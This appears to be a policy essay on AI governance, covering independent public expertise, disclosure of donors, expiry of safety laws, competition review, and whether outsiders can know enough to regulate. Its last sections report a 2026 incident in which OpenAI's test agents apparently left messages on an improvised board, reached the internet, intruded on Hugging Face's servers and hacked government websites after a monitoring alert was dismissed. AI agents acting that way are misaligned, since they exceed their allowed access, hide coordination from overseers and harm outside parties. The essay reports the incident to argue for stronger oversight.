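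Public expertise would make governments less dependent on what companies choose to tell them. Wei and colleagues recommend research funding from outside the industry, access to data and computing power for academics, and better careers in government. The United States already has a federal testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead it, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from the agency and preferred to choose their own evaluators. Stosz's move to one of those evaluators, Transluce, illustrates how hard it is for governments to keep such experts.

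Disclosure is easy to require, but the experiments suggest that readers use it badly. It can also expose open donors to more scrutiny than secretive ones. Critics could trace Tallinn's grants, for example, because the fund that recommends them publishes the amounts. A disclosure rule should therefore cover everyone who tries to influence AI policy, including the accusers, and should require amounts and dates so that readers can tell a large recent payment from a small old one.

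Expiry dates suit agreements between companies better than they suit safety laws. When a joint slowdown lapses, the companies go back to competing, but when a safety law lapses because legislators can't agree, the public loses its protection. This happened in July 2023, when Congress failed to renew the programme under which federal inspectors checked high-risk chemical plants' security against terrorism. A safety law could instead require an independent review every few years and stay in force until legislators vote to change it.

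A competition review would ask whether a less restrictive rule could achieve the same safety. For a limit on computing power, for example, the competition authority could demand figures from each company and work out which would lose most. Its staff would need help from safety experts, because they might otherwise recognize a rule's harm to competition but overlook the disaster it was meant to prevent.

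### Can outsiders know enough?

One could object that only the companies understand their systems. Axios notes that their employees work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early data on future models months ahead. Wei and colleagues accept that industry must help make policy because regulators need its technical knowledge. An evaluator who has never trained a large model might ask for useless tests or overlook a serious fault.

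But a government can require companies to hand over information without letting them decide what follows from it. Having the information also didn't help OpenAI enough in 2026. One of its teams saw agents using the improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with the problems in July didn't grasp what this meant. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff decided the test could continue. Outside the company, Hugging Face caught the intruders on its own servers, and in September Transluce revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hacked American and Australian government websites.

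Outsiders can still find only the problems that leave evidence they can access. Hugging Face could study the attack on its own computers, but it could not have seen the messages agents were leaving inside OpenAI in May. Evaluators would have needed access to OpenAI's internal records to catch the problem then, and enough independence to report it when OpenAI's staff had decided to carry on.
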